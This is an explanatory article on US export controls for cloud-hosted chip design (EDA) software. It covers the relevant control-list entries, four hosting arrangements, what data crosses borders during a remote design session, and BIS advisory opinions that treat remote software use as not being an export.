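# Cloud-hosted chip design software and remote access under export controls

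## Chip design software, cloud hosting and the export rules on both

Electronic design automation, or EDA, is the software engineers use to design, simulate and check computer chips. A modern chip can have billions of transistors, far too many to arrange by hand, so a company without good EDA tools cannot design competitive chips. American firms dominate the EDA market. Since 2022 the United States has required licenses to export certain advanced EDA tools to China and some other countries.

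If a vendor sends a copy of a restricted program to a company in Shanghai, the vendor is exporting software and needs a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls on dual-use goods (goods with both civilian and military uses). If the program stays on a server in Oregon, an engineer at the company can log in over the internet, do the same work and produce the same chip. But the vendor hasn't sent a copy, and BIS has said in advisory opinions that this kind of use is not in itself an export of the program.

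Some lawyers and companies think this reading is right and want it kept. Some members of Congress want the law to cover remote access, since the engineer benefits from the tool either way. Some policy analysts would prefer more hosting because a vendor can monitor what happens on its own server and cut a customer off.

### From specification to tape-out

A chip project starts from a specification of what the chip must compute, how fast, and on how much power. Engineers turn this into register transfer level (RTL) code, which describes how data moves between small storage elements, called registers, as the chip's clock ticks. A synthesis tool translates the RTL into a network of logic gates. Other tools then place the gates, distribute the clock signal, route the wires, and check timing and power use. These steps produce a layout file, commonly in a format called GDSII, that gives the shapes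 on every layer of the chip. At tape-out, the engineers send this file to the factory, or foundry, which uses it to make photomasks. Engineers simulate the design throughout its development, because an error that reaches the foundry means new masks and months of delay.

Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA are the three largest vendors of chip design software, also called electronic design automation (EDA). In *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, Reinsch and Junusova write that the US lead in EDA is slowly shrinking and that China accounts for a significant part of the American companies' sales. Chinese vendors were far behind in tools for the most advanced chips when Richardson and Aarne, in *Holes In the Chip Design Software Export Controls*, examined how Huawei had obtained a 7-nanometer chip in 2023. At that time Empyrean, the leading Chinese vendor, sold a complete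 set of tools only for 28-nanometer chips, a manufacturing generation that the Taiwanese foundry TSMC introduced in 2011.

An EDA tool has no information about a particular factory until it is given a process design kit (PDK), a set of files in which a foundry describes its manufacturing process. A typical kit holds electrical models of the foundry's transistors, rules on how close together shapes may be, and libraries of ready-made circuit blocks. Without one, an engineer can still write and simulate RTL but cannot produce a layout that the foundry could manufacture. A few kits are open source, but foundries share many of the others only under a confidentiality agreement, according to Stony Brook University's staff guidance, *Using Process Design Kits (PDKs) in Research*. A stolen kit soon becomes outdated because foundries update their kits often. Richardson and Aarne estimate from the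 accounts of Chinese industry writers that updates come about once a month on average, and they add that a foundry generally supports only the latest version.

An engineer also needs a software key, the license key that lets a copy of the program run. Vendors usually license their tools for a fixed term; Richardson and Aarne found estimates of one year and three years. When the term ends, the customer needs a new key even though it still has the program.

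### Where the tools run

A hosted design environment keeps the tools, process design kits (PDKs) and project data on servers in a data center, and engineers use them over a network. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens all offered cloud versions when Richardson and Aarne wrote, though none had moved its whole business to the cloud.

Cloud services differ in how much the provider runs and how much it leaves to the customer. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology fixed the usual vocabulary in 2011:

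- Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) gives the customer processing, storage and networks, on which it can install and run whatever software it likes, operating systems included.
- Platform as a service (PaaS) lets the customer deploy its own applications, using programming languages and tools that the provider supports. The provider manages the machines and operating systems underneath.
- Software as a service (SaaS) gives the customer the use of the provider's own application. The customer controls little beyond a few settings.

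The practical difference between renting bare servers and using chip design software as a service is who holds the program. A chip company that rents bare servers has to obtain the EDA tools and license keys itself and install them there, so the vendor still delivers software to that company, though on rented machines. When the vendor offers the tool as a service, it can keep both the program and the key. An engineer in Shanghai might see the same thing on screen either way. Commercial offers often mix the two, with a cloud company supplying the machines and an EDA vendor the tools, and who holds the program and the key then depends on the contract and the server setup.

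### How the export rules sort an item

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), mainly under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The EAR apply to physical goods, software and technology, which here means the information needed to develop, produce or use an item. They require a license for certain exports, certain reexports from one foreign country to another, and certain transfers within a foreign country that change the item's user or use.

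An exporter first classifies the item. The EAR's control list gives each entry an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. In 3D006, the 3 stands for electronics and the D for software; an E in place of the D would mean technology. A design tool and the PDK it reads can therefore fall under different entries with different license requirements. Each entry also lists the reasons the United States controls the item, such as national security, regional stability or anti-terrorism. The exporter then checks the destination. For most entries, a country chart shows which reasons trigger a license requirement for which countries, but some entries name a group of countries directly. Country Group D:5, the countries under US arms embargo, includes China. Items that fall under the EAR but match no entry are labeled EAR99 and can go to most places without a license.

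An EAR99 program can still need a license because of who receives it. The Entity List names companies and institutions that BIS regards as a risk, and for many of them the license requirement covers everything subject to the EAR, including EAR99 software. Huawei has been on the list since 2019. Separate BIS rules can also require a license, whatever the item's classification, when an exporter knows the item will be used for supercomputers or the most advanced chip factories in China. An exporter may qualify for an exception to these requirements. Otherwise, the exporter has to apply to BIS for a license, and BIS reviews the more sensitive applications with a presumption of denial.

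### Which design software needs a license

Ordinary EDA tools face light export controls. Many come under entry 3D991, which covers software for developing common electronic components. *Classification Details*, a copy of the control list from April 2026, gives anti-terrorism as the only reason for controlling software under that entry, and the country chart does not require a license for China for that reason. Other tools are EAR99. UC San Diego's *Process Design Kit (PDK) Guidance* classifies all EDA software as EAR99, a classification that has been too broad since October 2022.

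The change came in August 2022 with a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule, *Implementation of Certain 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions on Four Section 1758 Technologies* (2022). Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of governments that coordinate their export controls, had agreed on the measure the previous December. The rule created entry 3D006, in force since 14 October 2022, for electronic computer-aided design (ECAD) software for chips with gate-all-around transistors. In these transistors, the gate that switches the current surrounds the channel on every side. BIS described this structure as key to chips at 3 nanometers and below. A tool falls under 3D006 if it is "specially designed" for developing chips with such transistors and also specially designed either for taking a design from RTL to GDSII or for optimizing power or timing. The vendor needs a license on national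 security grounds for a list of countries that includes China, whether or not a PDK is supplied with the tool.

The scope of the control on chip design software depends almost entirely on the term "specially designed". A program that places gates and routes wires works in much the same way for gate-all-around chips as for chips with the older, fin-shaped transistors. Export Compliance Daily's *Semiconductor Companies Seek Clarity on New BIS ECAD Software Control* (2022) reports that Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens jointly asked BIS in September 2022 how the term applied to software common to both. The EAR define it in two steps. Under the first, software is covered if its development gave it properties peculiarly responsible for the controlled function. Under the second, it is excluded if, roughly, an equivalent is already used in uncontrolled products, or if the developer intended it for both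 controlled and uncontrolled products. In a separate filing, Synopsys asked BIS to confirm in writing that EDA software could qualify for this exclusion.

Depending on how the "specially designed" test is applied, 3D006 may cover only the software components specific to gate-all-around transistors and leave the large general-purpose programs uncontrolled, or it could cover a vendor's main products. BIS acknowledged in the rule that the test can be difficult to apply to particular ECAD software, and it asked the industry to identify the features that especially suit gate-all-around design. Richardson and Aarne report that vendors used the uncertainty to adjust their tools and keep selling similar ones in China. They count this among the gaps in the controls, but they also say that the adjusted versions lacked gate-all-around functions. One would expect vendors to sell tools without the controlled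 capability under such a rule, so this looks more like the limited effect of a narrow control than like evasion.

In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) added entry 3D907 for software that reconstructs a chip's layout from electron microscope images, which is used to copy chips rather than design them. Under entry 3E905, the same rule put a worldwide license requirement on the manufacturing technology for gate-all-around transistors, but stated that the entry does not cover EDA tools or finished layout files. It also narrowed the controls on PDKs, so that neither 3E905 nor the older technology entry 3E001 applies to a PDK unless it includes libraries for chips listed under 3A001.

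The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took the larger step on design tools in December 2024 with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). Entry 3D992.b covers ECAD software for combining several dies (separate pieces of silicon) into one multi-chip device. In the rule's introduction, BIS described complex three-dimensional floor plans and advanced simulation of signal interference. The legal text is broader, requiring only that the tool do floor planning and that it design or simulate the dies and their package together.

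Entry 3D993.b covers ECAD software for chips made by multipatterning, in which a factory splits one dense layer among several exposures. This lets factories make advanced chips on older lithography machines. Entry 3D993.c covers computational lithography software for deep ultraviolet masks, the kind those older machines use. This software predicts how a pattern will print on the wafer and corrects the mask accordingly.

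Both of these paragraphs use the phrase "designed or modified", and 3D992.b uses "designed". The release that the vendors invoked for 3D006 applies only to the phrase "specially designed", which none of the three contains. On their face, then, they don't let a vendor release a multipatterning tool from control by showing that it also serves simpler chips. Foundries have used multipatterning in logic chips from roughly the 20-nanometer generation onward, so 3D993.b could cover more everyday design work than 3D006 does.

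How much that matters depends on who needs a license. Anyone exporting 3D992 software to Macau or a Country Group D:5 destination needs one. The 3D993 entry instead refers to a separate paragraph of the regulations. BIS explained that items in the matching equipment entry, 3B993, have legitimate uses in less advanced factories and so did not warrant a license requirement for whole countries. The law firm Blank Rome (2024) described the new group of entries as aimed mainly at China and the rest of D:5.

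| Entry | Design software covered | Compliance date | License requirement when introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D006 | Tools specially designed for gate-all-around chips | 14 October 2022 | National security list of countries, including China |
| 3D907 | Recovery of chip layouts from microscope images | 6 September 2024 | Worldwide, with an exception for countries that have equivalent controls |
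| 3D992.b | Design of multi-die devices | 31 December 2024 | Macau and Country Group D:5 |
| 3D993.b | Design for multipatterning | 31 December 2024 | Set by § 742.6(a)(11) of the EAR |
| 3D993.c | Computational lithography for deep ultraviolet masks | 31 December 2024 | Set by § 742.6(a)(11) of the EAR |

An older entry, 3D001, can also matter. As BIS amended it in December 2024, it includes software specially designed for developing the advanced AI chips in entry 3A090, but that description would be hard to apply to a general-purpose tool that also designs phone chips. In May 2025 BIS went well beyond the list by sending letters that required the three vendors to seek licenses for sales to China. It withdrew the letters in July. Its interim final rule of 19 November 2026 deals with remote access to advanced chips.

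The December 2024 rule also settled how the EAR treat software keys, effective 2 December 2024. A key takes the same classification as the program it unlocks, and if the program needs a license, so does the key. This applies to renewals too, so if a Chinese customer is added to the Entity List halfway through its contract, it keeps the copy already on its machines, but the vendor needs a license to send the next key. A license for the program normally covers the key as well. BIS named ECAD tools among the items it meant the rule to cover. The rule applies to exporting a key, though, and a vendor that runs the tool on its own server in Oregon can keep the key there instead of sending it to the customer.

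## What crosses the border when an engineer uses a hosted design tool

When an engineer in Shanghai uses a design tool hosted in Oregon, the program and its key stay on the vendor's server, but data crosses the border throughout each session. Screen images go to Shanghai, and keystrokes and design files go to Oregon. At the end of the project, someone usually wants a copy of the finished layout. How much data leaves the server, and who controls it, depends on how the customer gets access to the tool.

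Vendors were hosting design tools before there was a commercial cloud. *Cadence OnCloud SaaS and e-Commerce Platform* (McLellan, 2022) traces Cadence's efforts back to the early 2000s. Cadence later ran hosted design environments in its own data centers, then moved them to public clouds when these appeared. Today's services fall into roughly four arrangements.

### Four hosting arrangements

In vendor-run SaaS, the vendor installs and operates the tool for the customer. Under Synopsys' *Cloud Services Agreement*, last revised in December 2023, Synopsys hosts the tool in a dedicated environment on a cloud company's machines. Synopsys sells this as a web-based design environment with computing, storage, a UNIX desktop and its EDA tools already installed. Cadence's *SAAS Services Terms and Conditions* (2023) define "use" as remote access to the software and do not require Cadence to deliver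 a separate copy.

The vendor holds both the program and the license keys. The process design kit (PDK) belongs to the foundry, so the vendor can't simply include it. A Synopsys customer can upload a PDK if the foundry permits it. Synopsys can also make the PDK available on the server, but only to customers licensed directly by the foundry. The vendor knows the customer mainly as an account. Cadence gives login credentials to named employees or contractors, and only one person may use a set of credentials at a time. Synopsys lets the customer choose its users and accepts no obligation to confirm that the person using an account is one of them.

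Software sold under a SaaS contract doesn't always stay on the vendor's server. An addendum to the same Cadence terms covers versions of OrCAD X, a circuit-board design tool, that customers download to their own Windows computers and unlock with an activation key. Cadence's self-service platform, OnCloud, is mostly irrelevant to chip layout. Cadence lists circuit boards, microwave circuits and physical simulation among its uses, and an undated table of regions includes only the United States and India.

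A customer can instead rent servers from a cloud company and run the tools there under its own licenses. Synopsys calls this "bring your own cloud", or BYOC. The customer downloads the program, installs it on machines it is responsible for, and manages the PDKs itself. However, Synopsys' *What is BYOC (Bring Your Own Cloud)?* (2022) explains that the licenses are managed by a node Synopsys sets up for itself, in the same region and with the same cloud company. Cadence says that customers using its equivalent, Cloud Passport, can host the license server in their own cloud account. Siemens' *Calibre in the cloud* says customers can use their existing licenses for Calibre, its software for checking a layout against a foundry's rules. Siemens has also worked with Amazon Web Services (AWS) on guides for running its tools in customers' AWS accounts, Digital Engineering 24/7 (2023) reported.

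No one outside the customer can fully see who is using a tool on rented servers. The cloud company knows who rents the machines and the EDA vendor knows who bought the licenses, but the customer decides which engineers log in. The vendor does get some information back. Under Synopsys's standard terms, its tools may contact the company's servers to meter use and detect piracy. The same terms require a BYOC customer that resides outside the United States to keep both the servers and the users outside the United States, so a Chinese company couldn't use BYOC on servers in Oregon.

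A managed design chamber is a private environment that a vendor or contractor builds and runs for one customer, with controls on which files can enter and leave. Cadence's OnCloud Managed Service is close to this. According to Cadence's brochure (2024), customers enter by remote desktop or web browser, with the software already installed and the licenses managed for them. Cadence also says that foundries including TSMC and GlobalFoundries have approved the service for advanced chips. A chamber is of little use for layout without such approval, because the foundry decides where its PDK may go.

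*A New Era of Cadence Managed Cloud Service* (Zheng, 2025) says that Cadence's managed cloud service supports all of the company's tools and that hundreds of companies rely on it. *When Infrastructure Becomes the Bottleneck in Chip Design* (Khera, 2026) gives some examples, all from Cadence's own marketing. Condor, a processor designer, was working productively within a week. PsiQuantum, a quantum computing company that needed strict control over its design data, had fewer delays around PDK updates after it moved to the service. Siemens also runs managed environments, including one for analog and mixed-signal design and one for checking circuit blocks with Calibre.

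Chambers and vendor-run SaaS overlap. Cadence describes its managed service as SaaS-enabled, and Synopsys's SaaS customers also get a dedicated environment. In both cases the vendor usually holds the program and keys, and the PDK sits on the server under the customer's license from the foundry. The useful difference is that engineers in a chamber can work on the whole project, but someone else decides which files they can take out. The customer's administrator manages the user accounts on a system the vendor operates.

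Finally, a chip company can let engineers abroad log in to servers in its own data center, as a US company with a design office in Shanghai might. The company holds the program, the keys and the PDK, and it knows who the engineers are because it employs them. The EDA vendor may know little more than how many licenses it sold. Synopsys's own staff log in to company systems remotely. Citrix, which sells remote desktop software, quotes a Synopsys representative who wants the IT team to be able to block copying, pasting and file transfers after login.

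Vendors also rent out emulators, which are large machines that engineers configure to behave like a planned chip so that they can run software on the design before the chip exists. According to Synopsys' *Easy, Flexible, and Secure Emulation*, the company keeps its ZeBu emulators in its own data center. *ZeBu Cloud SaaS Burst* (Scherer, 2023) explains that Synopsys also hosts the computers that compile a customer's source code for the emulators. Cadence offers its Palladium and Protium machines from a data center under contract. Siemens rents out capacity on its Veloce emulators, provides a full service for newcomers, and hosts machines that customers own or lease.

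Remote emulation mostly resembles vendor-run SaaS. The vendor keeps the machine and its software, and the customer uploads a design. Emulation usually works from RTL, before the design is tied to a factory process, so the customer rarely needs to upload a PDK. Akeana, another processor designer in Khera's account, ran overnight checks on Palladium Cloud and got system-level feedback two days after changing its code. Without such a service, it would have needed access to an emulator elsewhere.

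### A session from login to layout

Suppose an engineer in Shanghai uses vendor-run SaaS through a remote desktop. To log in, the engineer sends credentials and gets a connection. In a 2022 security paper, Synopsys describes checking users through its SolvNet accounts and the identity service Okta, which requires a password and a second factor. If the login runs through a web portal, the server also sends the code for the portal's pages, but this code isn't the design tool.

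The server then draws the tool's windows, compresses the picture and streams it, encrypted, to the engineer. Cadence's terms list AppStream, an AWS service for streaming applications, among the products that support Cadence's service. The engineer's computer needs only software to decode the stream. The design tool's object code runs on the server and doesn't reach Shanghai.

The engineer's computer sends keystrokes, mouse movements and any uploaded design files to the server. Synopsys' *EFFECT Photonics Improves Time to Market for DSP ASIC Design*, an account of one SaaS customer, mentions copying existing designs from the customer's own site into the hosted environment. When the engineer starts a job, the tool requests a license, and Synopsys's metering service records when the job takes and returns it. The licensing exchange can happen entirely between machines on the vendor's side, in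 which case the engineer never receives a key.

When the engineer opens a layout, the images on the screen can show the shapes of the foundry's transistors and library cells to scale. If two wires are too close together, the checking tool typically identifies the broken rule and gives the required distance. The engineer may also be able to read the PDK's manual. Foundries often encrypt some of the kit's models so that the tool can use them but a person can't read them. But the engineer can write down or photograph anything readable on the screen, even though the PDK files stay on the server.

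Tool documentation can reach the engineer in a similar way. Synopsys's SaaS users can open manuals from within the design environment, and customers can also find documentation on the company's SolvNet support site. Under BYOC, Synopsys lets customers make a reasonable number of copies of the documentation. Synopsys can also add its support staff to a SaaS customer's environment to debug a result, and the engineer may learn things from them that aren't in any manual.

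The tools produce reports on whether the design works, how fast it runs and how much power it uses. An engineer can read these on screen or, if the settings allow it, download them. Synopsys and Cadence treat the output as the customer's data, but Cadence excludes any of its own software, code or library elements in it. A timing report may include values from the foundry's PDK, such as the delay through a logic cell.

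AWS's *Data Loss Prevention*, a guide to AppStream, describes separate settings for the clipboard, file transfers and printing. The operator of the streaming service can allow pasting into the session but not out of it, allow uploads but not downloads, or turn these functions off. Such settings can stop a PDK file from leaving through the session, but they can't stop someone from photographing the screen.

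The most valuable file is usually the finished layout. It contains the geometry of the customer's chip and may include copies of the foundry's library cells, but it doesn't contain the design tool or its key. Synopsys lets SaaS customers download certain data from their storage for a fee it discloses beforehand. The customer can also have the layout sent from the server to the foundry, so it doesn't have to pass through the engineer's computer. Khera describes a design services company that planned to do the full tapeout of an AI server chip inside Cadence's environment.

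Hybrid services make the flow of files harder to follow. With the hybrid version of Synopsys Cloud, an engineer submits a job to their company's local scheduler, and the service runs it on cloud machines when more capacity is needed. Synopsys says the service automatically synchronizes the necessary data and results between the two sites in real time. Results can therefore arrive on local computers without anyone choosing to download them. Cadence's Clarity 3D Solver Cloud, which simulates electromagnetic fields, instead keeps the design data on the customer's computers and sends only encrypted simulation data to the cloud.

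The four arrangements differ mainly in who controls the server and which files can leave it.

| Arrangement | What stays on the server | What the engineer sees | What the engineer can download |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor-run SaaS | Program, keys and PDK files, under the vendor's control | Tool windows, layouts, readable PDK data, manuals and reports | Designs, reports and the finished layout, where the vendor's settings allow it |
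| Customer's licenses on rented servers | Program and PDK files, under the customer's control; keys there or on a vendor's node | The same | Whatever the customer allows; technically this can include the program and PDK |
| Managed design chamber | Program, keys, PDK files and project data, in a restricted environment | The same, within each user's permissions | Files that the chamber's rules or administrator release |
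| Company's own servers | Program, keys, PDK files and project data, under the company's control | The same, within each user's permissions | Whatever the company's IT settings allow |

### A team in Shanghai, with servers in Oregon or Malaysia

The legal arguments are easier to compare with one set of facts. Consider a hypothetical design project:

- A Chinese company that is not on the Entity List employs a team of Chinese nationals in Shanghai. They are designing a phone processor with gate-all-around transistors.
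- An American vendor provides the design tool as vendor-run SaaS. The tool falls under entry 3D006, and nobody disputes its classification.
- A foundry outside China has licensed its PDK to the company, and the vendor has put the kit on the server.
- The servers use ordinary processors and have no AI chips.
- The team works through a remote desktop. It can see layouts, readable PDK data and tool manuals, but it can't download the program, the PDK files or the manuals. It never receives source code or a license key.
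- The team can download simulation reports and, at the end of the project, the finished layout file.

Suppose first that the servers are in Oregon. The program and its keys stay in the United States. The team in Shanghai sends its commands and design files to Oregon and receives screen images, reports and eventually the layout.

Now suppose the vendor uses servers in Malaysia. Before anyone in Shanghai can log in, the vendor has to copy the program to those servers. It also has to put a license server there or let the Malaysian machines get licenses from elsewhere, and the PDK files have to be in Malaysia too. The sessions then work as they did before, and the engineers might not notice the change, but the images, reports and layout now travel from Malaysia to China and needn't pass through the United States.

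Moving the servers therefore adds a transfer of the program to Malaysia, but the team in China still doesn't get a copy. These technical facts don't determine whether the vendor legally needs a license in either case, and neither does Synopsys's standard contract. Under its export clause, Synopsys doesn't have to provide access to controlled products until all required licenses are in place, but the clause doesn't specify when access by itself requires one.

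### Processors, emulators and AI chips

The example uses ordinary processors because they can run the main steps of chip design, from simulation to the final checks on a layout. A Cadence manager told EDACafe (2022) that customers could run these steps on tens of thousands of CPUs through the company's managed SaaS. Siemens, working with AMD and Microsoft, ran Calibre's rule checks on a production 7-nanometer design and found that adding cores sped up the run until it reached about 4,000. More cores help because they can check different parts of a large layout at once. Much of the work also involves irregular data and branching decisions, which CPUs handle better than chips built to repeat the same arithmetic on large blocks of numbers.

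Some design steps, such as circuit simulation, computational lithography and the simulation of heat or electromagnetic fields, consist largely of arithmetic that graphics processors (GPUs) can speed up. GPUs are also the most common chips for AI. A design company might therefore use a CPU cluster for most of its layout work and rent GPUs for particular simulations. This division matters for any rule that applies to the chips in a data center rather than to the design software.

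Siemens built its Veloce CS emulation system on a purpose-built emulation chip and on programmable AMD chips with circuits that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture (Siemens, 2024). Such emulators can be very powerful for testing chip designs without containing the processors that companies use to train AI models.

The newer AI features are more likely to need AI chips, at least when they use large language models. In July 2026 Khera described AI agents that search the logs of failed verification runs, group related failures and suggest likely causes. Cadence's managed service can support such work with models on Google Cloud that have access to a customer's design data. Synopsys sells an assistant called Copilot and programs such as DSO.ai that try many design alternatives to find better ones. Programs like DSO.ai may still do most of their computing on CPUs, since each alternative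 requires ordinary design jobs.

Customers can get these Synopsys features without using vendor-run servers. Synopsys offers Copilot for both its SaaS and BYOC deployments, and BYOC now includes a customer's own data center. Khera promotes AI agents as part of Cadence's managed service, but doesn't describe them as exclusive to it. An assistant installed locally may still use a language model that runs elsewhere. If it sends questions to a model in another country, parts of the design may go with them, and the answers come back as text that the engineer can keep.

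## The case that using hosted software is not an export

On this view, a vendor in Oregon doesn't export its design tool when customers in Shanghai use it remotely, because nobody in Shanghai receives the software. The argument starts from the definition of "export" in the EAR, which BIS applied to cloud computing in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014. Cloud companies and their lawyers have relied on those opinions since.

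### What counts as an export

BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, in the version current in April 2026, gives the definition in section 734.13. Outside some special cases, an export is one of the following:

- shipping or transmitting an item out of the United States, in any manner
- releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which is a deemed export
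- transferring registration, control or ownership of certain spacecraft to foreign persons

Sending a copy of the program from Malaysia to China would be a reexport.

The argument depends on what the vendor transmits. An engineer in Shanghai who uses the tool remotely receives pictures of its windows and can't run them as a program or copy the tool from them. If the pictures contain controlled technology, the vendor may be exporting that technology, but it isn't exporting the program.

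The deemed export rule supports this reading because it expressly excludes object code, the form of a program that a machine runs. If a Chinese engineer visited the vendor's office in Oregon and ran a tool covered by entry 3D006, the vendor would not have made a deemed export of the program. It would be odd to say that the same engineer receives the program by doing the same work over a network. The comparison isn't conclusive, though, because the user's location is important in export law.

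BIS has also defined "export" more broadly when it wanted to. Under section 734.17, making certain encryption software available for transfer abroad over a network is an export unless the provider takes adequate precautions. The EAR contain no such provision for design tools. Even the encryption provision concerns people abroad obtaining the code, so it arguably doesn't cover a vendor that lets them use a program but not download it.

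According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), a 2016 amendment lets a company store unclassified technology or source code on a foreign server without exporting it, as long as the company encrypts the data end to end to a set standard and does not intentionally store it in a Country Group D:5 country. The export happens later, if the company gives someone abroad the means to read the data.

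BIS therefore considers more than whether data crossed a border. Critics of the hosting position could argue that if a password can amount to an export under this rule, a login to a design tool should too. Supporters can reply that the password lets its holder read the technology or source code itself, while a login to a hosted tool lets the engineer use object code without being able to obtain it.

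### The 2009 opinion on rented computing

In October 2008 a company asked BIS how the EAR applied to cloud computing and to grid computing, an older way of pooling many computers. Customers of these services stored data or ran programs on data they supplied. According to the company, the provider couldn't see which application a customer was running, and the software customers downloaded to connect was generally open source.

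BIS (2009) said that providing computing capacity is a service and is not subject to the EAR, because the provider doesn't ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user. But if the provider sends the customer software that is subject to the EAR, it exports that software. The EAR also apply if the provider explains how to use the service through manuals, instructions or consulting that are not publicly available.

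The vendor of a hosted design tool therefore has to check anything it gives the customer for connecting to the server. A publicly available remote desktop program would cause no difficulty, but the vendor needs to be more careful with its own manuals and support staff.

BIS also considered who exports the results of a customer's computing. Under the EAR, the exporter is a person in the United States who, as a principal party in the transaction, has the authority to decide on and control the shipment. A principal party is one that receives the transaction's primary benefit. BIS reasoned that a user who takes data out of the cloud receives the primary benefit, but a user abroad can't be the exporter because the exporter must be in the United States. The provider isn't the exporter either, unless it acts as the user's agent.

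This seems to leave nobody as the exporter, which is awkward. But it helps the vendor in the Shanghai example, since the team's download of its finished layout would not be the vendor's export. That could change if the vendor sent the layout to a foreign foundry on the team's instructions, because the vendor might then be acting as the team's agent.

The EAR can restrict a service that involves no export. BIS pointed to section 744.6, under which an American provider needed a license if it knew that its service would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. Knowing includes being aware that such assistance is highly probable. Otherwise, BIS said, a provider didn't have to ask about a customer's nationality.

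In another answer, BIS addressed License Exception APP, which let companies export certain computers and software without applying for a license, on the condition that nationals of five countries did not use them, even remotely. BIS said this condition still applied when the recipient used the equipment to provide a cloud service, but not when it was impossible to tell which machine a user had reached. BIS could therefore restrict remote use by setting conditions on an item's export, without calling the use itself an export. If a vendor needed a license to send a design tool to Malaysia, BIS could attach similar conditions to the license.

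### The 2011 opinion on foreign administrators

Cloud companies employ foreign nationals to run their systems, and these employees may be able to see technology that customers have uploaded. In 2011 BIS concluded that a cloud company did not need deemed export licenses for these employees, because it was not the exporter of its customers' data.

The reasoning is hard to defend. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) objects that someone who gives a foreign national access to controlled technology makes a deemed export without being an exporter in the ordinary sense, which is why the export is called "deemed". Nixon Peabody's *The Export Control Implications of Cloud Computing* (2011) repeats the criticism and adds that the opinion seems to shift the burden to the customer, who must then keep its technology away from the cloud company's foreign staff.

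The 2011 opinion also gives little support to the case for design software. It covers technology that users put on the server, whereas the vendor owns the design tool and chooses to offer it. A PDK that the vendor has installed for a customer isn't obviously the customer's own data either. A vendor defending its hosted service would do better to rely on the other two opinions.

### The 2014 opinion on hosted applications

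BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) addresses a case much closer to a hosted design tool. The company that requested it described an online store whose customers used a full-featured application in the cloud instead of downloading it, which most people would now call SaaS. The company asked whether the 2009 opinion applied, and whether certain foreign government users would need a license to use encryption software this way.

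BIS answered that there was no export of software. The user sends data to the American server and has the processed data sent back, but the program doesn't move. BIS therefore saw no basis for requiring a license for the government users, as long as the software was on a server in the United States. However, it warned that there "may be export of technology in this context".

The encryption question matters because it involved restricted software and restricted users. Sending the company's customers a copy of the program could have required a license, but BIS said that they could use the program without a license. An engineer in Shanghai running a 3D006 tool hosted in Oregon is in much the same legal position.

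BIS also said that a company could use a license exception to export the encryption software to a non-government recipient in most countries to set up a store there. If government users then ran the software, BIS said, no reexport took place. By the same reasoning, the vendor has to comply with the EAR when it copies the tool to the servers in Malaysia, but it doesn't reexport the tool to China each time someone in Shanghai logs in.

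DeButts (2014), a lawyer writing soon afterwards, said that the opinion completed the explanation of how SaaS providers could serve foreign customers without export authorization. That is a slight overstatement, given BIS's warning about technology. A chip design tool is more likely than a photo editor to reveal technology that the EAR control, because it may display a foundry's process data.

### The test that follows from the opinions

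Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) sums up BIS's historical position. A company could host commercial or dual-use software on a US server for foreign users without exporting it if those users:

- could not download the software
- did not receive any source code or object code
- did not receive a software license key
- did not receive controlled technology

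The team in Shanghai meets the conditions on downloads, code and keys if the vendor has set up the server properly. Whether it meets the condition on technology depends on what the layouts, PDK data and manuals reveal. A customer that runs the tool on rented servers under its own licenses could fail several of these conditions, because it may hold both the program and a key.

Wiley describes the November 2026 rule on remote access to advanced chips as narrowing this position without entirely overturning it.

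### How far a vendor can rely on the opinions

BIS's *The Jurisdictional Scope of Commodity Classification Determinations and Advisory Opinions* (2010) describes advisory opinions as official guidance on how BIS interprets the EAR. They are not regulations or court rulings. BIS wrote in the 2009 opinion that any departure from the facts it had considered could lead to different obligations, and the law firm Morgan Lewis (2012) told clients that such guidance applies only to the facts discussed.

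The provider in the 2009 opinion couldn't see what its customers were running, while an EDA vendor supplies the application and can meter its use. That difference is significant, but BIS's main reason in 2009 was that the provider sent the user nothing the EAR cover. That reason didn't depend on the provider's ignorance, and BIS gave essentially the same one in 2014 about an application the provider had chosen to offer.

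The EAR also state that nobody may rely on an advisory opinion as a determination that an item is "subject to the EAR". This doesn't seem to undermine the 2009 opinion, because BIS explained when it added the sentence in 2010 that it was concerned with other agencies' powers. For example, an exporter can't use a letter from BIS to show that the State Department's arms export rules don't apply.

A vendor that wants more certainty can ask BIS about its own service. BIS's rules require the request to identify the parties, the intended use and the tool's classification. BIS could then say whether the vendor needs a license, or is likely to get one, but the answer wouldn't oblige BIS to issue it.

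BIS could presumably also change its interpretation, so a vendor has no assurance that it can continue relying on the opinions. The vendor would still have a fairly good defense for what it did while they stood, because BIS would find it hard to justify penalizing conduct that matched its published guidance. All three opinions were still on BIS's *Advisory Opinions* list in May 2026.

### Why companies want to keep the rule

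Companies also have practical reasons for treating services differently from goods. A customer with its own copy of a program can keep it after falling out with the vendor, try to bypass the license key, or give it to someone else. If the software is hosted, the vendor can close the account, and the customer keeps the designs and reports it has already produced but can't produce more.

US law already restricts some services through other rules. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)*, a comment on the 2014 opinion, points out that an American company hosting software for a user in Iran would be exporting a service under Treasury Department sanctions, even if BIS saw no export of software. Supporters of the present definition can therefore argue that the government can stop a harmful service without stretching the meaning of a software export. This argument is weaker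 for China, because the United States has no comparable general ban on services to Chinese companies.

All software on a server in the United States is subject to the EAR unless an exclusion applies, including most commercial programs that need no license for most destinations. If remote use were an export, every foreign login to a payroll program or photo editor on such a server would count as one. The provider would have to consider the program's classification, the user's location and the Entity List, and a Huawei employee might need a license to open a hosted spreadsheet.

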